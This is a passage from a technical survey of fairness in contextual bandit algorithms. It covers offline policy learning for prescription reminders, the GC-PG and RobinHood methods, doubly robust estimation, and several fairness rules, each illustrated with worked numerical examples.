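Li, Yee and colleagues suggest that a system with many students could consider more characteristics as it collects more data, so designers would not have to settle the list in advance. Ling and Ziani propose a similar approach for overlapping groups, in which pooled averages guide the choices for an intersection of groups until it has enough data of its own. Neither team tested its proposal.

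Both proposals would reduce the losses from learning about many small groups at once, but the smallest groups would wait longest for choices based on their own data. With a threshold of 1,000 observations, a group with 1% of arrivals would reach it after about 100,000 rounds, compared with 2,000 for a group with half of the arrivals. If the arm chosen from pooled data is wrong for the small group, as in the example with groups A and B, its members receive lower rewards throughout the wait. A designer could shorten the wait by setting a lower threshold for groups whose early results fall well below those predicted from the pooled averages.

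## Prescription reminders: how optimising past data widened the gap

The algorithms in the previous sections learn by trying options on the people they serve, but an *offline contextual bandit* learns only from a record of past choices. Each entry contains a user's context, the arm that user received and the reward. The rule that made those choices is the *logging policy*. From this record the algorithm learns a new policy, which the operator can examine before it affects anyone. Offline learning suits medicine, where experiments on patients can be costly or dangerous.

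Offline learning avoids exploring on new users, but a reward gap can still come from the available arms or from the new policy's choices. The algorithm also depends on which arms the logging policy chose for which users. If no patient over 80 received an evening message, the record contains no direct evidence about how these patients respond to one.

Guo and colleagues applied this kind of learning to text messages that remind patients to pick up a prescription. They estimate that the policy with the highest pick-up rate would help both women and men but widen the gap between them.

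### The reminder records

The dataset contains 320,120 records. The context is a list of 1,578 numbers describing the patient, the arms are 12 sending times, and the reward is 1 if the patient picks up the prescription and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues trained one policy to maximise the average reward and another to do so while limiting the gap between women and men.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
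| Past data | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Optimised without a limit | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Optimised with a limit | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The first row describes what happened to real patients. The other two are estimates from the same kind of records, because the researchers did not run either policy in a live trial.

If the estimates are right, optimising without a limit raises the pick-up rate by 7 percentage points for women and 4 for men. Adding the limit then lowers the women's rate by 1 point and raises the men's by 2, which returns the gap to its original size. The limit therefore also raises the overall pick-up rate if women make up less than two thirds of the patients.

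That is odd, because a limit can never raise the highest achievable reward. Any policy that meets the limit was also available without it. The differences may be due to rounding or noise, or training without a limit may have stopped before reaching the best policy. If training stopped early, part of the wider gap came from poor choices for men, which better training could have corrected without any fairness rule.

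### Whether the wider gap is unfair

Under the policy without a limit, there are 4 more pick-ups per 100 men than in the past, and 7 more per 100 women. A service that rejected the policy only because the gap grew would give up both gains. Sending times, like videos, are not scarce, so women's gain does not reduce men's pick-ups.

Men have a better argument if they compare the policy with the alternative rather than with the past. With the limit, two more in every 100 men would pick up their medicine, and one fewer in every 100 women. Someone who prioritises the worse-off group would prefer the limit, and so would someone who cares only about the total, provided the groups are of similar size. In the student simulation, closing the gap often harmed both groups, so these views supported different choices.

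Because the policy receives each patient's gender, the service could also use the policy without a limit for women and the one with a limit for men. On the same figures, the pick-up rates would be 0.80 for women and 0.75 for men. The gap would be 0.05, but men would do as well as under the limit and women slightly better. Insisting on a gap of 0.04 would be a small case of levelling down, since it would lower women's rate without raising men's. Some people would object to separate rules for women and men, although a policy that takes gender as an input may already treat them differently.

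The seriousness of a gap also depends on which prescriptions patients don't collect, but an uncollected skin cream lowers the average as much as an uncollected heart drug.

### How the limit changes training

Guo and colleagues call their algorithm GC-PG, for "group-constrained policy gradient". The policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each sending time. *Policy gradient* training changes the network in small steps, each of which makes sending times with high estimated rewards more likely. The algorithm looks for the policy π that solves

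maximise V(π) subject to |V_w(π) − V_m(π)| ≤ ε

where V is the mean reward over all patients, V_w and V_m are the means for women and men, and ε is the largest gap the designer will accept.

The algorithm enforces the limit with *Lagrange multipliers*, which work like adjustable fines for exceeding it. One multiplier, λ, applies when women are too far ahead, and another, η, when men are. Training repeats these steps:

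1. Estimate each group's mean reward under the current policy.
2. Raise λ if women lead by more than ε and lower it otherwise, but never below zero. Adjust η in the same way for men's lead.
3. Multiply women's rewards by 1 − λ + η and men's by 1 + λ − η, then take the next step towards a higher total.

With λ = 0.2 and η = 0, women's rewards have a weight of 0.8 and men's have a weight of 1.2. If the groups are the same size, a change that raises men's reward by 0.010 and lowers women's by 0.012 now counts as an improvement.

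Guo and colleagues cap both multipliers at 0.5, which keeps the weights between 0.5 and 1.5. Without a cap, a group's weight could become negative, and training would then lower that group's reward. The cap prevents this, but it also limits what the algorithm can achieve. If the best time for a woman is 6 p.m., it is still the best after the algorithm multiplies all her rewards by 0.8. A policy flexible enough to choose the best time for every patient would therefore make the same choices with any positive weights. Reweighting matters only where the groups compete, for example because the network is too simple to suit both or training stops early.

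GC-PG therefore cannot reliably close a gap in best attainable reward. The paper's theorem about training convergence does not guarantee that the resulting policy meets the limit.

### Estimating the reward of a choice nobody made

To train a policy this way, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened if patients had received their messages at other times. One approach fits a *reward model* that predicts the outcome for any patient and sending time, but its predictions may be wrong. Another uses only the records in which the logging policy made the same choice as the new policy, and divides each reward by the probability that the logging policy would make that choice. Errors in those probabilities make the estimate inaccurate, and small probabilities can make it very noisy.

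The *doubly robust* estimator, which Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied to contextual bandits, combines the two. For a new policy that always picks one arm per patient, each record contributes

predicted reward of the new choice + w × (observed reward − predicted reward of the recorded choice)

If the two choices match, w is 1 divided by the logging policy's probability of making that choice; otherwise, w is zero. The second term uses the matching records to correct the model's errors.

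Suppose the record covers 100 men. Half, chosen at random, received a morning message and the rest an evening one. Of the 50 who received an evening message, 40 picked up their prescription. The new policy always sends messages in the evening so, ignoring chance variation, its true pick-up rate is 0.80. The table shows each method's estimate if the model wrongly predicts 0.70, if the analyst wrongly believes the probability of an evening message was 0.4, or if both errors occur.

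| | Model only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model wrong | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability wrong | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Both wrong | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.825 |

For example, the wrong model predicted 35 pick-ups among the 50 evening patients, but there were 40. With the right probability, the doubly robust estimate is therefore 0.70 + 2 × (40 − 35)/100 = 0.80.

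The correction is particularly useful for measuring a gap between groups. If women's true evening rate is also 0.80 and the model estimates it correctly, the model alone would produce a gap of 0.10 that does not exist, and GC-PG would then reweight the groups to remove it.

### Whether past sending times were random

The estimates are also reliable only if no unrecorded factor influenced both the sending time and the outcome. Guo and colleagues write that the service sent each message as soon as the medicine became available, and they treat this as "a proxy for a random logging policy". But when a medicine becomes available depends on when the patient saw a doctor, what the doctor prescribed and how busy the pharmacy was. Someone with a sudden infection may see a doctor in the evening and be keener to collect the medicine than someone who renews a routine prescription in the morning.

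Suppose, for example, that sending times have no effect. Half of the women get their prescriptions in the evening and pick up 80% of them, while the other half get theirs in the morning and pick up 66%. For men, the rates are 73% and 65%. The averages are then 73% for women and 69% for men, as in the past data. An algorithm that treats these times as random would send every message in the evening and predict rates of 80% and 73%, the same as the estimates without a limit, but the real rates and the gap between them would not change.

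The 1,578 features may capture enough about patients to remove much of this bias, but they cannot make up for the service never having held a message back. If a medicine is ready at 9 a.m. and the new policy schedules the reminder for 6 p.m., the patient has to wait nine hours for it. The evidence about 6 p.m. comes from patients whose medicine had only just become ready, so the records contain no evidence of what such a delay would do.

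Other reminder records contain clear signs that reminders were not sent at random. *Effectiveness of Short Message Service Reminders on Timely Pick-up of Antiretroviral Therapy* covers 18,941 scheduled pick-ups of HIV medicine in Mozambique, about a third of them with a reminder. Patients in their first six months of treatment accounted for 62% of the pick-ups without a reminder but 54% of those with one. The two sets of pick-ups also differed in patients' age and sex and in the mix of clinics. A simple comparison of pick-up rates would mix the effect of the reminders with the effects of these differences.

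Analysts can at least measure how much a hidden factor would matter. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2026) studies methods that calculate the worst result a new policy could have, given an assumed limit on the influence of unobserved factors, and notes that earlier methods were often too pessimistic. For the reminders, such an analysis could show how strong a hidden link between sending time and motivation would have to be to cancel men's estimated gain.

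### Why a live trial is still needed

Even if sending times were assigned at random, only some of the records would help evaluate a new policy. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* that if the logging policy uses K arms about equally often, a policy that picks one arm per user matches only about 1/K of the records. With 12 sending times, about 26,700 of the 320,120 records would match. For two groups of equal size, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 0.01, so sampling error alone would probably not explain a rise from 0.04 to 0.07. But this calculation assumes that sending times were random and that the policy was chosen without looking at the records used to test it.

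It is also unclear what the reward measures. Guo and colleagues define it as picking up the prescription, but they also describe the recorded outcomes as "click responses" and the results as engagement rates. A patient who taps a link may not collect the medicine. *PAME-AI* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate project on prescription messages in which the same five researchers recorded clicks and pick-ups separately. They tested 20 wordings in a live randomised experiment with 74,908 patients, and the best new wording raised the click rate from 61.3% to 68.8%. A similar trial could assign sending times at random, including delays, and compare pick-up rates for women and men.

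If the reward is clicks, maximising it could even reduce pick-ups. Lee and colleagues simulated a quickly observed reward that had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome of interest across individual users. Yet choosing the arm with the highest quick reward halved that outcome compared with choosing at random, because the arms that most inflated the quick reward were the worst for the outcome.

Reminders do not always change behaviour. Milzer (2024), in *New JAMA Study Shows Text Messages Can Be Ineffective as Medication Refill Reminders*, reports that in a randomised trial of over 9,000 patients who had delayed refilling their medicines, text reminders did not improve how regularly they refilled them over a year. The trial did not compare sending times, but it gives a reason to doubt large estimated gains from timing until someone tests them.

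### RobinHood's safety test

GC-PG aims for a policy whose estimated gap is within the limit. An older algorithm, RobinHood, requires strong statistical evidence before it accepts a policy. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, designed it to work with many definitions of fairness, including a limit on the reward gap. It has four steps:

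1. Split the records into two parts.
2. On one part, search for a policy that has a high estimated reward and seems likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. On the other part, calculate an upper confidence bound on the policy's gap. The true gap exceeds this bound with a probability of at most δ, which the user sets, for example at 5%.
4. Return the policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return no policy.

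The probability that RobinHood returns an unfair policy is then at most δ. The split matters because a policy tends to look better on the records that the algorithm used to find it.

This guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose the test uses 800 records from two equal groups, and the logging policy chose among four arms at random. About 100 records per group would then match the new policy. If each group has a mean reward of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 0.07, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.12 above the estimate. Even a policy with a measured gap of zero would fail the test if the limit were 0.03. A policy that gave everyone a reward of zero could pass, because its rewards would not vary.

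### Three datasets with a starting gap near zero

Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on classification datasets that they converted into bandit problems. Each class became an arm, and the reward was 1 if the policy picked the person's true class. *Adult* has two classes, for income above or below $50,000. *Drug* has four, for how recently a person used a drug, and *Student* has four, for final grades. Because the true classes are known, the researchers could score every policy on people left out of the training data.

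The table shows average results over 30 runs with a random logging policy. (An early table in the paper swaps the race and gender results for *Adult*. The labels here follow two later tables, which agree with each other.)

| | Limit | Gap in past data | No limit: gap, reward | GC-PG: gap, reward | RobinHood: gap, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.165, 0.792 | 0.061, 0.801 | 0.083, 0.757 |
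| Adult, race | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.084, 0.805 | 0.058, 0.798 | 0.035, 0.775 |
| Drug, gender | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.081, 0.470 | 0.046, 0.489 | 0.018, 0.123 |
| Drug, education | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.086, 0.526 | 0.033, 0.521 | 0.024, 0.137 |
| Student, parents' education | 0.07 | 0.021 | 0.138, 0.611 | 0.049, 0.612 | 0.042, 0.507 |

All five gaps grew when no limit was imposed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the starting gap is close to zero by construction. A policy that picks one of k classes at random is right with probability 1/k for everyone, which is 0.5 for *Adult* and 0.25 for the other two. Any policy that learns something will open a gap if one group's classes are easier to predict.

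In *Adult*, the reward measures how predictable people's incomes are, and a correct guess does not benefit them. About 89% of the women in the census data earn $50,000 or less, compared with about 70% of the men, so a policy that ignored every feature and always chose the lower income class would have a gender gap in reward of about 0.19, larger than the optimised policy's 0.165.

The researchers also used a logging policy that picks one fixed class 90% of the time, which creates larger starting gaps. Optimisation then widened four of the five gaps but narrowed the one between education groups in *Drug* from 0.131 to 0.072. The reminder data started with a gap of 0.04 in real outcomes rather than an artificial one, but they lack the known answers.

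GC-PG reduced the gap in all 15 combinations of dataset, group and logging policy in the main comparison, with little change in overall reward. Its average gap still exceeded the limit in six of them, and RobinHood's did in five. Small differences between gaps in *Drug* are weak evidence because the test set has only about 560 people. With that few people, two groups of equal size with a true gap of zero would show an average gap of about 0.03 by chance.

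GC-PG had a higher reward than RobinHood in all 15 cases. The difference was largest in *Drug*, where RobinHood got about half the reward of random guessing. It met the limit of 0.03 by choosing badly for both groups, an extreme form of levelling down.

With a limit of 0.05 instead, RobinHood's reward for the gender comparison in *Drug* rose from 0.123 to 0.509, and RobinHood beat GC-PG under all three logging policies. By the calculation above, with so few records, a useful policy should fail the safety test at either limit. The increase therefore suggests that the comparison depends heavily on how Guo and colleagues implemented the test, as well as on the method itself.

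To avoid sacrificing reward for a small gap, Guo and colleagues suggest training policies with several limits and discarding any policy that another beats for both groups. The operator then keeps the remaining policy with the smallest gap. This would reject RobinHood's policies for *Drug* at the limit of 0.03 as long as the candidates included a reasonable alternative. However, choosing among many policies makes it more likely that the chosen one only looked good by chance. *SNPL* (2025) notes that when data are noisy, a policy that seems to meet a guarantee on one part of the records often fails on the other. Correcting for the number of candidates reduces that risk, but with many candidates the guarantees can be too conservative to help an operator decide.

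## Fairness rules that govern choices instead of group rewards

Fair-LinUCB, GC-PG and RobinHood are all designed to limit the difference between two groups' mean rewards. Most other fairness rules for bandits instead restrict which arm the algorithm may favour, how much its choices may differ between similar users, or how often it must choose each arm. An algorithm can follow such a rule while one group of users keeps receiving lower rewards.

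A small example lets us compare the rules. Alice and Bob are students who differ only in gender, and the service has two videos, one with a female speaker and one with a male speaker. A speaker of the student's own gender adds 0.3 to the reward. The video with the female speaker is also better made, which adds 0.1 for both students.

| | Female speaker | Male speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.5 |
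| Bob's expected reward | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Half of the students are like Alice and half are like Bob. If everyone gets their best video, women average a reward of 0.9 and men 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The way to close the gap completely with the least loss of reward is to show women the male speaker a quarter of the time, which lowers women's average to 0.8 without raising men's.

### Never favour a worse arm

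*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies a different problem, in which the arms are people, such as loan applicants from different populations. Its rule is that a worse applicant must never have a better chance of being chosen than a better one. Formally, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of arms, the algorithm gives arm i a higher probability of being chosen than arm j only if i has the higher expected reward in that round. The rule does not require equal outcomes for the populations.

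If all the rewards were known, an algorithm could follow this rule without losing any reward by always choosing the best arm. LinUCB breaks the rule while learning, because it sometimes chooses a worse arm whose reward is uncertain.

For problems without contexts, Joseph and colleagues propose FairBandits, which relies on *chained confidence intervals*. Two arms are linked if their confidence intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. The algorithm picks with equal probability among the arm with the highest upper bound and all arms chained to it, and permanently drops the others.

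Suppose the intervals for three videos are 0.70 to 0.90, 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.40 to 0.60. The third video is almost certainly worse than the first, but the algorithm still has to choose all three equally often. The first and second might be equally good, so they need equal chances, and so do the second and third for the same reason. The algorithm drops the third video only when the second interval stops overlapping with at least one of the other two.

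This caution adds a lot of regret when there are many arms. With k arms, the regret of FairBandits over T rounds is of order √(k³T), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(kT) for the best algorithms without the rule. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can avoid the dependence on k³. In their hard case, the arms' means lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and neighbouring means are either equal or about 1/(3k) apart. Telling neighbours apart takes on the order of k² observations of an arm. Until then the algorithm must choose uniformly, which gives each arm only about one round in k, so collecting those observations takes on the order of k³ rounds.

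If the video service runs FairBandits separately for women and men with δ = 0.05, everyone first gets a random video and both groups average 0.7. The two videos differ by 0.4 for women, so their intervals separate after about 400 women. For men the difference is only 0.2, so separation takes about 1,900 men. If the groups arrive at the same rate, the gap between them rises from zero to 0.2 when the women's intervals separate, because women then average 0.9 while men still average 0.7. It falls to 0.1 once the men's intervals separate too. The rule does not limit any of these gaps, because it compares videos for one student and not students with each other.

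A catalogue that favours one group would make rewards unequal even during the waiting period. In Huang and colleagues' main catalogue of 100 videos, random choice gives women 0.12 more reward than men. The cube of 100 is a million, and their simulation had 5,000 users, so an algorithm that followed the merit rule could have been choosing at random throughout.

### What the algorithm must know before it may choose

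With contexts, the reward lost to fairness depends on how hard it is to predict rewards with confidence. Joseph and colleagues show that fair learning is closely tied to a model called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and it is judged by how many times it gives the second answer. Their fair algorithm runs a KWIK learner for each arm and picks an arm uniformly at random whenever any of them answers "I don't know".

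For linear rewards, this gives regret of order T^(4/5) × k^(6/5) × d^(3/5), plus a term of order k³. The bound is sublinear, but with 100 videos and the 134 numbers in the student simulation, it is useful only after about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

Fairness can slow learning even more with other kinds of reward. Suppose a video works only for students who have every attribute on an unknown list drawn from d possible ones. An ordinary algorithm can assume that the video fails for a student until the data show otherwise, and its regret is at most of order k²d. But this assumption is unfair to videos that would have worked. For a fair algorithm, the number of uninformed rounds can grow like 2^d, which is about a million for 20 attributes.

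*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) achieves far lower regret under a stricter rule by assuming more about the problem. Joseph and colleagues' rule covers the contexts that arrive, whereas *uniform* fairness requires the same condition to hold simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every context that could arrive. This protects an arm that suits a rare kind of user even before any such user arrives.

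With linear rewards and δ of order 1/T, the best possible regret is of order log² T under this rule and log T without it. In round t, the algorithm can be confident that two arms differ only if the difference exceeds roughly √(log T / t). If the difference is smaller, it must give both arms equal chances. The share of users affected and the reward each of them can lose are both proportional to this threshold, so round t adds about log T / t to the regret, which sums to about log² T over T rounds. An algorithm that may act on its best guess makes mistakes only when the difference is below about 1/√t, which gives log T instead. For a million rounds, the extra factor is about 14, ignoring constants.

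The result assumes that near-ties are uncommon and that each arm, here a video, is clearly the best for some fixed share of users. It also assumes that contexts vary continuously, which strictly speaking excludes a yes-or-no feature such as gender.

Zhang and Wang say their rule protects items and the people behind them, such as creators and sellers, whereas Fair-LinUCB protects users. Low regret does not guarantee creators fair treatment. If two videos are almost equally good, showing only one barely reduces users' reward but deprives the other's creator of an audience. An attacker who falsifies an amount of reward that hardly grows with T can also cause unfair choices in a fixed share of rounds without changing the order of the regret.

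### Similar chances for similar users

*Lipschitz fairness* compares users instead of arms. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* studies it for two arms. If p(x) is the probability that a user with context x gets arm 1, the rule requires

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for every pair of contexts, where a smaller L is stricter. An ordinary policy breaks the rule at the *decision boundary*, where the best arm changes, because it treats two nearly identical users on either side completely differently.

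Suppose a share x of a student's coursework is geometry and the rest is algebra, with x spread evenly from 0 to 1 across students. The geometry video is better by x − 0.5, so it is the right choice when x is above 0.5. With L = 5, the best fair policy never shows it when x is below 0.4, then raises the probability of showing it steadily to 1 at x = 0.6. Students at 0.49 and 0.51 get it 45% and 55% of the time. In general, the best fair policy randomises only within a distance 1/L of the boundary.

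The loss is small because the arms are nearly equal there. The share of users affected and the reward each can lose are both of order 1/L, so the average loss per round is of order 1/L² once L is large enough. In the geometry example it is 1/(24L²), or about 0.0017 for L = 5. This average does not shrink over time, so regret against the best unrestricted policy grows linearly.

The paper therefore measures regret against the best fair policy. Over T rounds, its algorithms have regret of order √T when the context has up to three numbers and T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when it has d ≥ 4, up to logarithmic factors. With four numbers and a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, ten times √T. No fair algorithm can improve on these rates when distance is the sum of the differences in each number. More numbers make the problem harder because the best transition depends on how many users lie on each side of the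 boundary, and the algorithm has to learn this all along the boundary, even if it already knows every reward.

The rule makes Bob worse off. If gender is a 0 or 1 in the context and the students are otherwise the same, the distance between them is 1. With L = 0.5, their chances of seeing the female speaker may differ by at most 0.5. The policy with the highest total reward always shows her to Alice and shows her to Bob half the time. Alice still gets 0.9, but Bob falls to 0.7, so the gap doubles to 0.2. If the designer decides that gender should not count towards the distance, both students must have the same chance of seeing her. The best policy then shows both of them the female speaker, because that video has the higher total reward. It suits Alice better than Bob, so the gap widens to 0.3.

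The paper's tests on real data measure how much the fairness rule reduces accuracy across all users combined. The algorithm guessed incomes in the *Adult* census data and employment status in the *Jobs* dataset. After 32,768 rounds, loosening the rule by raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased the share of correct guesses from 74.3% to 76.8% for *Adult* and from 54.0% to 57.5% for *Jobs*. Always guessing the lower income would be right for about 76% of the people in the full census data, so the *Adult* result is a weak test of how much the rule reduces the accuracy of a policy that has learned a lot about its users.

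### Correcting feedback about a group

In another line of work, the arms are candidates who belong to groups, and being chosen is the benefit. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, consider a lender that picks one loan application per round. The lender soon sees the down payment, but it cares about the final repayment, which comes much later. If down payments understate how good one group's applicants are, an algorithm that learns from down payments will choose that group too rarely.

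One algorithm estimates each group's average reward as a function of the context. For an applicant from the disadvantaged group, it subtracts that group's predicted average from the applicant's estimated reward and adds the other group's. In round t, it picks an applicant at random with probability t^(−1/3), which shrinks over time, and otherwise picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Its regret, measured in the unbiased reward, is of order T^(2/3) over T rounds.

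The correction assumes that both groups have the same average true reward, which the lender cannot check from the biased feedback. In a test on household incomes in the Philippines, the algorithm chose male-headed and female-headed households about equally often, even though the female-headed ones often earned more. Schumann and colleagues attribute the income difference largely to women who work abroad. If they are right, the difference in reward is real rather than a measurement error, and the algorithm gave up income to offset it. The researchers present the test only as an illustration.

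If the video service grouped its two videos by the speaker's gender, the algorithm would treat every systematic difference between them as bias, including the difference that makes each video suitable for one student. After the correction, both videos would have the same estimated reward for Alice, and likewise for Bob, so the video each student watched would depend on the confidence widths. The gap could close or widen, but not because either student had received a more suitable video.

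### Ranking candidates within their own group

Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, avoid the assumption of equal averages by never comparing rewards across groups. For example, a university hiring researchers can compare each candidate's citation count with those of others in the same field, since it cannot sensibly compare counts across disciplines. A candidate's *relative rank* is the share of their own group with a lower expected reward, and the fair policy chooses the candidate with the highest rank.

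The algorithm has to learn both the rewards and their distribution in each group. It uses half of the past rounds to fit the coefficients and the other half to estimate the distributions, then picks the candidate with the highest estimated rank. It needs no deliberate exploration. If each of K groups sends one candidate per round, independently of the others, each group has the top-ranked candidate with probability 1/K, so the algorithm keeps collecting data on all of them. Its *fair regret*, the total shortfall in rank, is of order √(dT) + K³, up to logarithmic factors.

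Ordinary regret can still be linear. Suppose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 in group A and from 0.6 to 1 in group B. Always choosing B earns 0.8 on average. The fair policy chooses each group half the time and earns about 0.57, so it earns about 0.23 less per round than always choosing B, however well it has learned. It still earns more than the 0.5 from random choice, because it picks good candidates from both groups.

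Grazzi and colleagues found the same pattern in US census data. In each round, the algorithm chose among ten people from the six largest ethnic groups, and the reward was an estimate of the chosen person's income. It selected about the same percentage of candidates from every group, whereas algorithms that maximised reward selected smaller percentages from four of the six. Its ordinary regret was lower than that of random choice.

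For the two videos, ranking within groups changes nothing. The female speaker's video does as well with Alice as it does with anyone, while the male speaker's video does as badly with her as with anyone, so Alice gets the first and Bob, by the same reasoning, the second. The gap stays at 0.1. (The guarantee would not apply here, because the same student determines both videos' rewards.)

### A minimum share for every arm

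*Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule. In every round, before the context is known, each arm must have a probability of at least v of being chosen. Over T rounds, with M possible contexts and K arms, the paper's algorithm has regret of order √(TMK log K) compared with the best fixed policy that meets the minimum, even if an adversary sets the rewards.

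The minimum does not reduce performance if each arm is the best choice for at least a share v of users. In a simulation with two contexts, one of which occurred only 10% of the time, performance began to fall once v exceeded 0.1. When the rule forces poor choices, an algorithm that uses the context can make them in the contexts where they reduce performance least.

Chen and colleagues also ran a quiz with 37 pairs of people, each with one person from the United States and one from India. They set the minimum v to 0.33. Each question was about one of the two countries, and the algorithm chose which person in the pair would answer it. Pairs answered 56% of questions correctly when the algorithm took the topic into account and 49% when it did not. Both versions used the same minimum, so the difference is evidence for using context and not for the fairness rule.

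With equal numbers of women and men, the video service meets any minimum up to one half by showing everyone their best video, and the gap remains 0.1. But if men are only 10% of students and the minimum is v = 0.3, the service must show the male speaker in 22% of women's rounds. Women's average falls to 0.81, and the gap almost disappears through levelling down. If women are the 10% instead, the service must show the female speaker to some men, and the gap grows to 0.14. The minimum protects the speakers, but its effect on students depends on which group is larger.

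### The same reward if the user's gender had been different

Huang, Zhang and Wu's rule in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* does concern users' rewards. It requires a user's expected reward to be within a threshold τ of what it would have been if the user's sensitive attribute had been different. Unlike parity between group means, this rule applies to each user separately.

Alice might have differed from Bob if she had been a man, because gender may also have affected her education, job or choice of courses. To work out her *counterfactual* reward, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, and must assume that the data include any important common causes of those variables. In the student simulation, each step of education adds 0.10 to the reward. If Alice would have had one more step of education as a man, her counterfactual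 reward with the male speaker is 0.9, the same as her actual reward, and the policy is fair to her. If gender has no effect on education, her counterfactual reward is 0.8, and the policy fails for any τ below 0.1. Nobody can observe Alice as a man, so no data can directly show which case is true.

The result also depends on whether the video changes along with Alice's gender. If the service would have shown a male Alice the video with the male speaker, the difference is at most 0.1. If the comparison holds the video fixed, the difference is 0.3 for either video, and neither video would be acceptable at τ = 0.1.

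Suppose gender has no effect on education, the video may change and τ is 0.05. Men already get their best video, so the service can meet the rule only by lowering women's average to 0.85 or less. Counterfactual fairness then narrows the gap by levelling down, and women lose at least 0.05 per round for as long as the service runs.

Huang, Zhang and Wu's algorithm avoided the unfair decisions that Fair-LinUCB made, but had higher regret. The researchers used a causal model to judge which decisions were unfair, so this result is only as reliable as that model. Their reward also did not include gender match, so the experiment does not show how their algorithm would behave with a catalogue that suits one gender better.
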